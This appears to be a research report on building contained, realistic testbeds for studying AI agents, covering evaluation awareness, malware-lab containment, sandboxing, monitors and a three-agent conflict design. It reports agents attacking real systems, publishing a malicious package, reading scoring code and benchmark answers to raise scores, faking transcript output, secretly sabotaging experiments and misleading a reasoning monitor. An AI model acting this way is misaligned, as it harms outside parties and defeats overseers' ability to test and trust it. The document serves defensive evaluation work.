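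Anthropic's replays are a better test of impossibility because they changed only one thing, which was to offer the research model a way out. The model gave up in every replay that began when its target disappeared. In replays that began after it had started debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The way out had a large effect, but a smaller one once the model had put effort into an alternative.

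Instructions also became less effective with delay. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one turn of its own work, and 40% after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. A test that gives an agent a rule and an immediate chance to break it may therefore make the agent look more obedient than it would be later in a task.

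When questioned shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged in about 88% of replays that its actions might affect real systems. This share had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. If realistic details can influence a model at all, they are probably most likely to do so before it settles on a plan, but the replays mostly tested them around or after that point.

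### Other agents in the test

Much less is known about how the number and variety of agents affect behaviour. Slocum and colleagues ran one real agent at a time, while a program imitated its peers and left notes in a shared directory. GLM 5.2 reasoned about these other agents only 2% of the time, even after obvious signs of them, while GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time and often shared exploits with them. The effect of adding peers to a testbed may therefore depend heavily on the model.

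Asking peers for help was the hardest of the four behaviours to bring out, and few agents did it. They asked much more often when the researchers told them they had been trained to collaborate. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, so a testbed may have to reproduce that training. A testbed with an ordinary public model could have the right servers, messages and tasks and still fail to produce the behaviour.

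Programmed notes cannot reply, and Anthropic's simulation of the attack had the same weakness. Anthropic's migration experiment had real agents on every side, but it always used three. Researchers could repeat it with two or ten agents to see whether the number affects the results.

Groups also complicate evaluation awareness, because one agent's suspicion can spread to others. GLM 5.3 occasionally posted warnings that parts of its environment seemed simulated. If one agent in a group of 50 convinces the others, researchers no longer have 50 independent observations of how agents behave when they think a setting is real.

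### Measuring evaluation awareness

Concern about evaluation awareness predates the incidents. The main finding of a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues is its title, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Researchers have since tried to measure this awareness more precisely and to reduce it.

The simplest way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested. This misses models that suspect a test without writing it down. Another method is to show a model two records, one from a test and one from genuine use, and ask which is which. This can overstate awareness, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The true level of awareness is probably between the two measurements.

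*Trilemma* (2026), which studies conflicts between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, distinguishes agents that merely note that their situation is constructed from agents that also reason about what the test's author wants. The latter are more likely to be tailoring their behaviour to the test. In an extreme case, Slocum and colleagues saw agents break into the service that ran their sandbox and read the code that scored them. The agents concluded that asking others for help, which was the misbehaviour the researchers were measuring, would improve their scores. The researchers excluded these runs because the agents had misbehaved to raise their scores.

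Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate suspicion caused by the surroundings from suspicion caused by the task. They took records of their institute's everyday use of Claude Code, recreated the same tasks in a simulation, and asked models to pick out the simulated version. Models performed close to chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell it from genuine use, so making the surroundings more realistic won't hide a strange task. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the task would also seem strange in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there.

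Newer models are harder to fool with simulations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures realism as the share of comparisons in which a model rates the simulated record as more realistic than a genuine one. A perfect imitation would score about 50%. Simulations from the standard version of the auditing tool Petri scored 10% with Sonnet 4.6 and 2% with Opus 4.8.

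Ahlqvist and colleagues improved the simulations by having the auditor write four versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticised each version, the auditor revised it, and after two rounds the copy chose the most realistic of the four. The score rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 7% for Opus 4.8. In a separate set of coding tasks, running the tested model inside its developer's harness, such as Claude Code, raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 9% to 21%. Opus 4.8's score rose only from 2% to 3%, which could be chance. Better simulation helps, but the most capable models in the study still easily recognised most of the simulations.

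More realism also changed which failures appeared. In the original simulations, harmful requests tended to be obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused them. In the more realistic ones, the harm built up gradually during routine work, and the model went along more often. GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell. Much of that behaviour had been drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic simulations lacked the heavy-handed set-up that prompted them. A crude test can therefore reveal one problem in a model while hiding another. Part of the change may have occurred because the revised simulations followed the researchers' original scenarios less closely, especially with GPT-5.5.

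### Does suspicion make models behave better?

The evidence on how much realism is needed is mixed. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models a research job at an AI company and a chance to interfere with an experiment they might object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected it was being tested in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced misbehaviour, partly by trying them on this model, so its overall sabotage rate comes from a scenario fitted to it.

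*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely less often in episodes where it suspected an evaluation (24%) than in the rest (39%). But one model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, decided that the test probably required it to pour a chemical buffer, and poured it. A model that suspects a test has a reason to guess what the tester wants, and may guess wrong.

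An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also be realistic. OpenAI's agents knew they were working on a public benchmark when they attacked Hugging Face, so Slocum and colleagues doubt that awareness of being tested was the main cause of the misbehaviour they reproduced. If researchers want to know how agents behave during evaluations, hiding the fact that the testbed is an evaluation would make it less realistic.

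### Malware that detects analysis

Security analysts have faced a similar problem for decades. Some malware checks for signs that it is running on an analyst's machine, such as traces of virtual-machine software or the absence of a human user, and does nothing suspicious if it finds them. Other malware waits until a typical analysis would have ended. Analysts respond by making their machines look used, letting programs run longer, and running the same program on different kinds of machine to see whether it behaves differently.

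The comparison with malware explains why a clean result from an obvious test is weak evidence, and why a testbed should include long runs and signs of ordinary use. But it doesn't predict how a language model will behave when it recognises a test. Malware behaves well when it detects an analysis machine because its author wrote the check to help it hide. A language model has no such fixed rule, so recognising a test can make it behave better or worse. A malware check also tends to give the same answer each time on the same machine, whereas Mythos 5's answers changed during the run.

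Running an agent in two settings and comparing the results is still useful, but the second setting can't be the open internet if the agent might attack someone. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a safer method from OpenAI, which removes identifying information from real users' conversations and has a new model generate replies from points within them. Models suspected a test about as often in these replays as in actual use. Developers with records of several agents sharing a server could use the same method to study conflicts between them.

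### How a test can mislead in either direction

A simple formula shows how suspicion distorts a measured rate. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent treats its setting as fake. Let h_s be the rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and h_r the rate in runs where the agent treats its setting as real. Then

test rate = s·h_s + (1 − s)·h_r

Suppose agents treat the setting as fake in 80% of test runs but only 10% of runs in ordinary use. The table shows the effect for two hypothetical models.

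| Model | h_s | h_r | Rate in the test (s = 0.8) | Rate in use (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless when it thinks nothing is real | 0.4 | 0 | 32% | 4% |
| Careful when it thinks it is in a test | 0.02 | 0.2 | 5.6% | 18.2% |

The test overstates the careless model's rate eightfold and shows less than a third of the careful model's true rate. A researcher who saw only the test results would rank the two models in the wrong order.

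The size of the error depends on how much s changes and on the gap between h_s and h_r. If DeepSeek had suspected a test in half of its episodes, and the episodes had otherwise been alike, the measured rate would have been 0.5 × 24% + 0.5 × 39% = 31.5%, compared with 39% in a setting that aroused no suspicion. That error of 7.5 percentage points is modest compared with the ones in the table.

The calculation assumes that h_s and h_r are the same in the test as in ordinary use. They won't be if the test has impossible tasks, hours of provocation or unclear permissions and everyday work mostly does not. Improving realism corrects only the error due to s. If every run included an impossible task, even a perfectly convincing testbed would give a poor estimate of how agents behave when most of their tasks can be done.

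It also assumes that the agent first forms a belief and then acts on it. The incidents cast doubt on this. Mythos 5 mentioned real harm less and less after choosing its plan, which suggests that the plan shaped the stated belief. If so, sorting runs by what the agent said will put the harmful ones in the "fake" group almost automatically. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after calling their environment simulated. Taken literally, this means h_r = 0, and the models would be safe wherever they recognised that their environment was real.

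The earlier models failed to recognise that their setting was real. Mythos 5 treated the real internet as fake for most of its run, so its s in a real setting was closer to 1 than to 0.1. If the careless model in the table made that mistake in 90% of real runs, its rate in use would be 36%, higher than in the test. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards thinking a setting is fake because many of their training environments are simulated.

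Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The value of h_r therefore depends on whether researchers judge belief from the model's reasoning or from its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Researchers can avoid part of the problem of interpreting the model's statements by randomly assigning runs to real-looking or fake-looking cues and comparing what the agents do, as Anthropic did in its replays.

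### When a simple conflict is enough

A bare container may be realistic enough for a fight over a disk or a lock. The disk really is full, the other program really does stop, and installing software is an everyday task for agents. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that models find it harder to recognize a test when its task is ordinary. This realism is the strength of ClashBench, where Xie and colleagues found that agents in simple containers often damaged another task without being told to. Simple tests are also easy to repeat, which matters when an effect is only a few percentage points.

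Such tests can help show whether a behaviour can occur and what triggers it. For example, agents might take over a lock more often when they have no way to wait for it. That comparison can be sound even if both rates are unrealistically high, as long as agents are equally likely to suspect a test in both versions. Comparing models is riskier. Grok 4.7 called its setting a simulation about ten times as often as Grok 4.6, so a difference in their behaviour could reflect suspicion, character or both.

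The case for high realism is strongest when researchers want to estimate how often a harmful behaviour occurs in ordinary use, or to find out whether an agent hides its behaviour from people who might stop it. A low rate in an obvious test could mean either that the agent is safe or that it knows how to behave in tests. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) also argues against asking models to play a character, because a model that does something harmful may only be following the role. It argues instead for ordinary work with few instructions, where the agent has to learn about its situation from files, logs and policies. In an experiment on conflict, an agent could similarly discover its rival from a running process rather than from its prompt.

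Other questions call for one kind of realism more than the rest. To study how a conflict escalates, researchers need long runs and opponents that respond, but a plain server is enough. To learn whether agents will negotiate with strangers, they need several different models. To test whether agents respect one another's work, they need to give each agent believable evidence that the work belongs to someone.

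A researcher who is unsure how much realism is needed can start with a simple version and add one kind of realism at a time. Suppose agents lock each other out of a bare server in 30% of runs. If the rate stays near 30% after the server is given plausible users, months of old files and a normal history of activity, the extra detail was unnecessary for that question. If the rate falls to 5%, the simple version mostly measured how agents treat a server that nobody seems to use.

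## Keeping test traffic away from real systems

Even a closed testbed usually needs one outside connection, because the language model behind each agent runs on its provider's computers. Agents that install packages, read documentation or send email seem to need more connections. Malware researchers faced the same problem long before AI researchers did, since they also have to run hostile software in realistic conditions without harming anyone.

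### Malware laboratories

Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues had run a malware laboratory for six years when they described it in *GQ* (2011). They wanted to let the malware contact its controllers without letting it attack other people's computers. Like Potemkin, the laboratory had a single gateway between the infected machines and the internet. A "containment server" chose one of six ways to handle each new connection.

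| Treatment | What happens to the connection | A possible use with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | It goes through unchanged | A request to the language model |
| Limit | It goes through at a restricted rate | Repeated requests to a shared service |
| Drop | The gateway discards it | A scan of outside addresses |
| Redirect | It goes to a different destination | A request to a public registry goes to a local copy |
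| Reflect | It goes to a stand-in that accepts whatever arrives | An email to a stranger |
| Rewrite | The containment server changes its contents | A dummy password replaces a real one |

Kreibich and colleagues first ran each new malware sample with all its traffic going to a stand-in. Once they saw what the sample was trying to do, they permitted only the narrowest kind of traffic that would keep it working. For example, they might allow only web requests that resembled the malware's requests for instructions, because allowing all web traffic would also let through attacks on websites. In one of GQ's activity reports, a machine infected with the spam program Grum made 682 connections to its controller. It also attempted 144,997 connections to mail servers, and GQ sent all of the mail connections to its own stand-in instead.

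Starting with no traffic allowed also protected outsiders from unexpected behaviour. In 2008, published articles often said that certain machines in the Storm botnet only relayed messages and did no harm themselves. Kreibich and colleagues then found connections from their own Storm machines in the stand-in's records. The botnet's operator was trying to use the machines to plant malicious code in other people's web pages. A policy based on the published articles would have let these attacks through.

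Even traffic that looks harmless can cause trouble. While studying another spam program, the researchers allowed a single test email to Google's mail service. Google recognised the unusual greeting the program used with mail servers, and the laboratory's addresses ended up on a blacklist. The researchers stopped allowing such messages.

*Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) sets out rules for containment. At a minimum, researchers should redirect spam and attempts to infect other machines, and suppress attempts to flood a service with traffic. They should also describe their containment, explain how it affects realism, and ideally report any breaches. Rossow and colleagues surveyed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011, and in 75% of them the malware had internet access. Of the 28 papers for which containment was relevant, 71% did not mention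 it. Some of those researchers may have had good containment without reporting it, but readers could not tell.

Two of GQ's assumptions are less safe with language-model agents. Kreibich and colleagues assumed that malware could not break out of its virtual machine. They also assumed they could tell a program's requests for instructions from its attacks, and expected their method to work until the two became indistinguishable. An agent's requests vary much more than a spam program's, and an agent reading a website may send much the same requests as one looking for a weakness in it.

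### Blocking traffic by default

Under default-deny egress, the gateway blocks every outgoing connection that no rule allows. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published practices that it had asked all outside testers to adopt when running its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, these practices allow outside connections only to the model's API. This restriction would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, in which the barrier was missing. However, the agent can't look up documentation or download a tool it didn't expect to need, so it may seem less skilled than it is.

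The remaining connection, to the model, needs protection too. If an agent finds the key used to access and pay for the model, it could use the model outside the test or use up an allowance that other agents depend on. Anthropic's practice is therefore to keep keys outside the environment. One way is to use a relay, a program that receives the agent's requests and adds the real key before passing them on. This barely reduces realism, because ordinary work rarely requires an agent to see the key.

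AISI used a relay of this kind, giving its agent dummy keys and dummy addresses for the model. AISI also wanted to hide who was running the test, but the agent reached outside services without going through the relay and identified AISI as its operator. A relay can control an agent's traffic only if the gateway blocks every other route.

Some testbeds can remove the outside connection from the agent's machines altogether. In AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the agent's actions, such as running code, happen inside a sandbox. If the rest of the harness stays outside and contacts the model from there, the sandbox needs no outside connection. But tools such as Claude Code normally run on the machine they act on, so moving them outside would change the harness, which can change the agent's behaviour. With either design, researchers have to switch off any web search that the model's provider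 offers, because those searches run on the provider's own computers and the testbed's gateway can't block them separately.

### Containers, virtual machines and package mirrors

A network rule is little help if an agent breaks out of its container and takes control of the computer that enforces the rule. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of containers, puts each container inside a hardened virtual machine. AISI explains that an agent that escapes the container is still isolated from real infrastructure. The extra layer uses more memory and takes longer to start, but it makes the test only slightly less realistic for agents, since many ordinary servers are virtual machines. Virtual machines were a bigger problem for GQ, which kept some physical computers for malware that would not run on virtual ones.

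Anthropic has moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and has its pre-release models look for weaknesses in it. When the company reviewed recent internal tests that used its sandbox tools, it found no agent that had broken through the sandbox to reach outside resources. It also found that agents had used several configuration mistakes, but none led to a breach of an outside system. OpenAI's agents did get past a working barrier, so researchers have to guard against both breakouts and configuration mistakes, though the mistakes are much easier to find in advance.

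Agents often need to install software, but giving them access to even a few trusted websites can compromise a test. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* describes a case in which Frontier Security, an American testing company, tested the model Kimi in a sandbox that blocked most of the web but allowed access to GitHub for package maintenance. GitHub also held the benchmark's answers, so the model downloaded and read them. No outsider was harmed, but the test no longer measured what the company intended to measure.

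A local mirror holds copies of packages that staff choose before the run, so it doesn't need the outside connection that a package proxy uses to fetch packages when agents request them. GitLab (2026) discusses an agent that escaped through a proxy that could reach the whole internet, which meant that anyone who controlled the proxy could too. GitLab recommends limiting a proxy to the registries it serves and monitoring its traffic, which is normally so monotonous that misuse should stand out. A mirror that agents can't change is safer still, because they can't publish malware through it or use it to exchange messages. Like any replica, a mirror is less realistic than the original, since some packages will be missing.

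### Names and addresses that belong to nobody

If the gateway fails, a fictional target's name determines who receives the agent's traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has reserved some names and addresses that are safe to use. RFC 2606, from 1999, reserves the endings .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost, so nobody can register a public website under them. It also reserves example.com, but that is a worse choice for a target because it leads to a real website. RFC 5737, from 2010, reserves three blocks of 256 addresses for examples in documentation, including 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255.

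Private addresses, which GQ gave to its infected machines, don't work across the public internet. But the researchers' organisation may use the same addresses for its office computers, so an agent that reached the office network could attack a real machine at the address it had been told to attack.

Reserved domain names make a testbed look artificial, because they appear in many manuals in models' training data. This hardly matters for some experiments. Where it does matter, researchers could register a plausible name and keep renewing it, so that if the gateway failed, traffic to that name would go to a server they control.

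If researchers invent a company name without registering it, they should check company registers, existing websites and accounts on popular services for that name and similar spellings. They should repeat the check before each batch of runs, since somebody may have taken the name. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it had the same name as an invented one, and OpenAI (2026) reports the same kind of mistake when the same partner, Irregular, tested OpenAI's models. In that test, a model broke into a real website and used login details it found to operate the site.

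Unused package names carry the opposite risk. The package in the Mythos 5 incident caused trouble because it did not exist, so the model could publish one under that name. Checking that the name was unused would have given researchers false reassurance. They can instead put a harmless package with that name on the local mirror or remove the reference from the scenario.

### Separate runs and clean machines

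Parallel runs should not share anything unless the experiment is about sharing. GQ divided its network into "subfarms", each with its own machines, containment rules and supporting services, so several experiments could run at once without interfering with each other. Such separation doesn't extend to outside websites. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol found and reused a login credential that another developer's agent had left on an outside website during AISI's tests.

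A cache keeps copies of recently requested files so that the next request is faster. When test runs share one, they are connected in a way that is easy to overlook: an agent in one run may be able to see what another run requested, or change what it receives. Giving every run its own cache prevents this, but it takes more storage and makes downloads slower. It can also make the test less realistic, because agents in real workplaces share services. If that realism matters, researchers can let the agents within a run share a cache while keeping the runs separate.

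Resetting machines keeps one run from affecting the next. GQ could return a machine to a clean state automatically, for instance when a spam program had sent nothing for 30 minutes. Reinstalling a physical computer took about six minutes. But a freshly installed server has no old files, logs or half-finished work, so an agent may conclude that nobody uses it. Researchers can avoid this by saving a copy of a server with a believable history and restoring that copy before each run.

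### Checks before and during a run

Anthropic's practices require testers to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. Before starting a series of runs, they should also have the tested model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to get out. Staff supervise this test closely, run it without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. The test can reveal flaws that a person would miss, but a model that tries for an hour may still miss something that one of a thousand later runs finds.

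Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another one elsewhere. For the same reason, agents need a working command that ends the task without penalty. The Opus 4.6 agent in Anthropic's January incident had no such command. Adding one reduces realism only slightly, since agents in ordinary use can usually stop and tell the user what went wrong.

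Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Anthropic asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims like "You do not have internet access". If a network fault lets the agent reach the internet, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false, as it did in Anthropic's incidents.

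The instructions need to cover what access testers allow as well as what they forbid. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but did not explain how agents were allowed to use their internet connection. Even clear instructions can't replace a barrier. In Anthropic's replays, reminders about scope became less effective within a few turns. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

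Anthropic also wants a monitor to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout each run. The monitor would alert a person and end the exercise if the agent left its scope. In its own tests, Anthropic uses a classifier that can block actions. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by its most capable unreleased models. The malicious package from Mythos 5 was public for only about an hour, so an alert after 30 minutes could have come too late for some of the systems that installed it.

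A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may be misled by it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a separate monitor, designed to review reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. Testbeds should therefore have at least one simple rule that doesn't depend on the agent's explanations, such as ending the run if any machine contacts an address that isn't on the permitted list.

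### Reviewing the records afterwards

After its first review missed an incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed.

Reviewers had to search so many transcripts partly because nobody knew for certain which runs had been connected. If testers recorded the network configuration of every run, reviewers could begin with a complete list. They should also compare transcripts with the gateway's logs, because some of OpenAI's agents faked the output shown in their transcripts. A review can find faults that would otherwise affect the next batch, including cheating by agents that never left the testbed, though it can't undo harm. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, advises evaluators to search actively for cheating.

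### Government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) is for tests in which agents can run code or use networks and login details, or in which testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how an agent might misuse its access, and giving the agent short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. It also recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures, because staff may otherwise discover during an incident that the shutdown doesn't reach every machine.

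AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happen, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments. By 1 October, it had resumed most of its evaluations.

Neither AISI nor Anthropic can impose its practices on everyone. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to contribute to industry standards, not to mandate requirements. Anthropic can make testers accept its conditions before they receive an unreleased model. No developer can do that with a model that anyone can download, such as the version of Kimi that Frontier Security tested.

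### Should any test have live internet access?

After the incidents, some people called for stricter isolation, while others argued that isolation is part of the problem. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, and others told Insurance Journal that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. They want tests to resemble the threat as closely as possible, because a test that understates what a model can do might lead a company to release the model with inadequate safeguards. The Next Web (2026) points out that allowing such access would reverse a generation of practice. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that experts recommend air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any other network.

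Irregular's configuration mistakes caused several of the incidents, and it has a commercial interest in offering realistic tests, but Lahav's argument has some support from malware research. Rossow and colleagues also considered experiments much more realistic when malware had internet access, mainly because malware needs to contact its controller. But an agent in a test already has its instructions and model, so it needs a live connection less than malware does.

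Federico Charosky, founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, told Insurance Journal that models "are being tested on the internet, intentionally or not". This has happened, but that is a poor reason to do it deliberately. People whose systems an agent attacks haven't agreed to take part and, as in Anthropic's incidents, may not notice the attack.

Live access also makes results harder to repeat. *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* (Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti) makes this point about malware whose behavior depends on outside computers that researchers can't control. Similarly, an agent might fail a task only because a website it needs is unavailable that day. Researchers who tested two models on different days could mistake the effect of the outage for a difference in skill.

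A compromise is to allow only certain requests, as GQ did. This is easiest when researchers can predict what the agent will need, such as one manual, but then they can usually copy the manual into the testbed instead. It is much harder when the agent has to search freely, which is the ability that supporters of live access most want to test. Anthropic says that some evaluations may require access, but that it will first work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

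That condition seems reasonable for measuring cyberattack skills when no imitation of a real system is adequate. An experiment on conflict between the researchers' own agents would probably not need an exception, because access to live systems would add risk without providing another opponent.

### Why rare faults matter

Suppose each run has probability p of affecting a real system, and the runs are independent. The chance that N runs include at least one leak is

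P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In its July report, Anthropic identified breaches in six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about 0.004%. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach in 10,000 runs is about 35%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a breach rate of no more than about one in a million runs. A failure rate that seems negligible over a few runs can therefore be unacceptable for a company that does thousands.

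This value of p is only illustrative, because Anthropic selected the runs for possible internet access and they involved different models and tasks. Four of the six breaches came from the same task, and counting them as one event would reduce P to about 19%. In tests where AISI deliberately allowed internet access, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, ten independent runs would have a 57% chance of at least one such action.

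The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. If somebody forgets to close the network, every run with that configuration has the fault. Let q be the probability that a whole batch is misconfigured, and r the probability that a run leaks if it is. Assuming that runs in a correctly configured batch never leak,

P = q × [1 − (1 − r)^N]

If q = 1% and r = 0.43%, the average leak rate per run is about the same as before, and the expected number of leaks in a batch of 10,000 runs is still about 0.43. But P is now only about 1%, because 99 batches in 100 have no fault. The shared fault concentrates the leaks in the remaining batches, each of which would produce about 43.

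A few trial runs would probably miss such a fault. With r = 0.43%, even 100 trial runs in a misconfigured batch would have only a 35% chance of producing a leak. Trying to open an outside connection from each machine would reveal the fault almost immediately. If one run leaks, testers should stop the whole batch, because the other runs have the same fault.

The two incidents with matching names involved different developers, but both happened in the same partner's tests. So a developer that checks only its own systems can miss a fault that affects several companies.

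### A design for three agents and one server

The following experiment on conflict combines these measures. Three agents share a server that runs a company's stock database. Agent A has to upgrade the database, which takes it offline for 50 minutes. Agent B has to produce a report that needs the database online and unchanged for 50 minutes. Agent C has to rebuild an index, which locks out all other work for 50 minutes. The work has to happen in a two-hour maintenance period, which is long enough for any two agents to finish if they take turns, but not for all three.

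In half of the runs, researchers extend the period to three hours so that all three tasks fit, and change nothing else. If agents sabotage one another much more often in the two-hour version, scarcity is probably the reason. If they do it equally often in both, they may be reacting to the presence of unfamiliar agents or failing to work out that they could take turns.

Each agent has its own virtual machine and an administrator account on the server, which runs on a fourth. A fifth provides a local package mirror, a directory of names and addresses, and a message service that agents can use to write to one another or to their manager. A prepared reply from the manager identifies which task can wait. The agents can't reach the recorder, the controller that starts, stops and resets the machines, or the relay that holds the keys for the model. The relay gives each agent a separate allowance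 so that one can't accidentally use up another's.

| From | To | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' machines | Server | Work on the database |
| Agents' machines and server | Support machine | Downloading packages, looking up names, exchanging messages |
| Agents' machines | Relay | Requests to the language model |
| Relay | Model provider | The only traffic that leaves the testbed |
| Computer that hosts the virtual machines | Recorder | Copies of commands and network traffic, which agents can't alter |
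| Controller | Computer that hosts the virtual machines | Starting, stopping and resetting |

The gateway blocks and records everything else, including direct connections between the agents' machines. An agent that loses its access to the server therefore keeps running and can complain, negotiate or retaliate through the server's other users. The design can't show whether agents would attack one another's machines, but researchers could study that by opening those connections without opening any to the outside.

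The researchers have registered the names used for the company and its server. The agents' instructions allow them to use only the server and the support machine, and forbid access to the internet and the company's monitoring systems. The instructions don't mention interfering with other agents, because forbidding it would make the experiment a test of obedience and permitting it would make any sabotage hard to interpret. The wording is the same in every run, since small changes in what an agent believes it may do can have large effects.

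Before the first batch, and again after any change to the testbed, researchers carry out these checks:

1. They try to reach an outside server of their own from every machine, by name and by address. Every attempt should fail and appear in the gateway's log.
2. A copy of the tested model tries to get out of the testbed under supervision, inside a second sandbox.
3. Each task succeeds when its agent works alone, and the three tasks together fit into three hours but not into two.
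4. Each agent can use its abort command even after losing access to the server, and can't trigger another agent's.
5. A member of staff deliberately breaks a network rule, and the monitor ends the run.

The first check takes seconds, so the controller repeats it automatically before every run. The fourth check matters because an agent that could trigger the abort command could use it against its rivals.

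The monitor also has to distinguish the behaviour the researchers want to observe from behaviour that threatens containment. A general-purpose monitor might end the run as soon as one agent deleted another's account, before the researchers could see how the conflict developed.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One agent locks out another, stops its programs or damages its work on the server | Continue and record |
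| One agent aborts its task | Let the others continue |
| An agent tries to reach an outside address | The gateway blocks the attempt and the monitor ends the run |
| An agent attacks the relay, recorder, controller or gateway | End the run, and check the testbed before starting another |
| The recorder stops working | End the run |
| Any unpermitted traffic leaves the testbed | Stop every run, disconnect the relay and notify anyone affected |
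| All agents finish or abort, or four hours pass | End the run normally and reset every machine |

Researchers should report runs that the monitor ended early as a separate group. Discarding these runs might understate the sabotage rate by removing the most aggressive agents, because an agent willing to attack its rivals may also be more willing to attack the testbed. Counting them as peaceful because no sabotage had happened yet could understate it too. Researchers can give the sabotage rate for completed runs and the number of runs that ended early, then show what the overall rate would be if all of the runs that ended early had ended in sabotage, and if none had.
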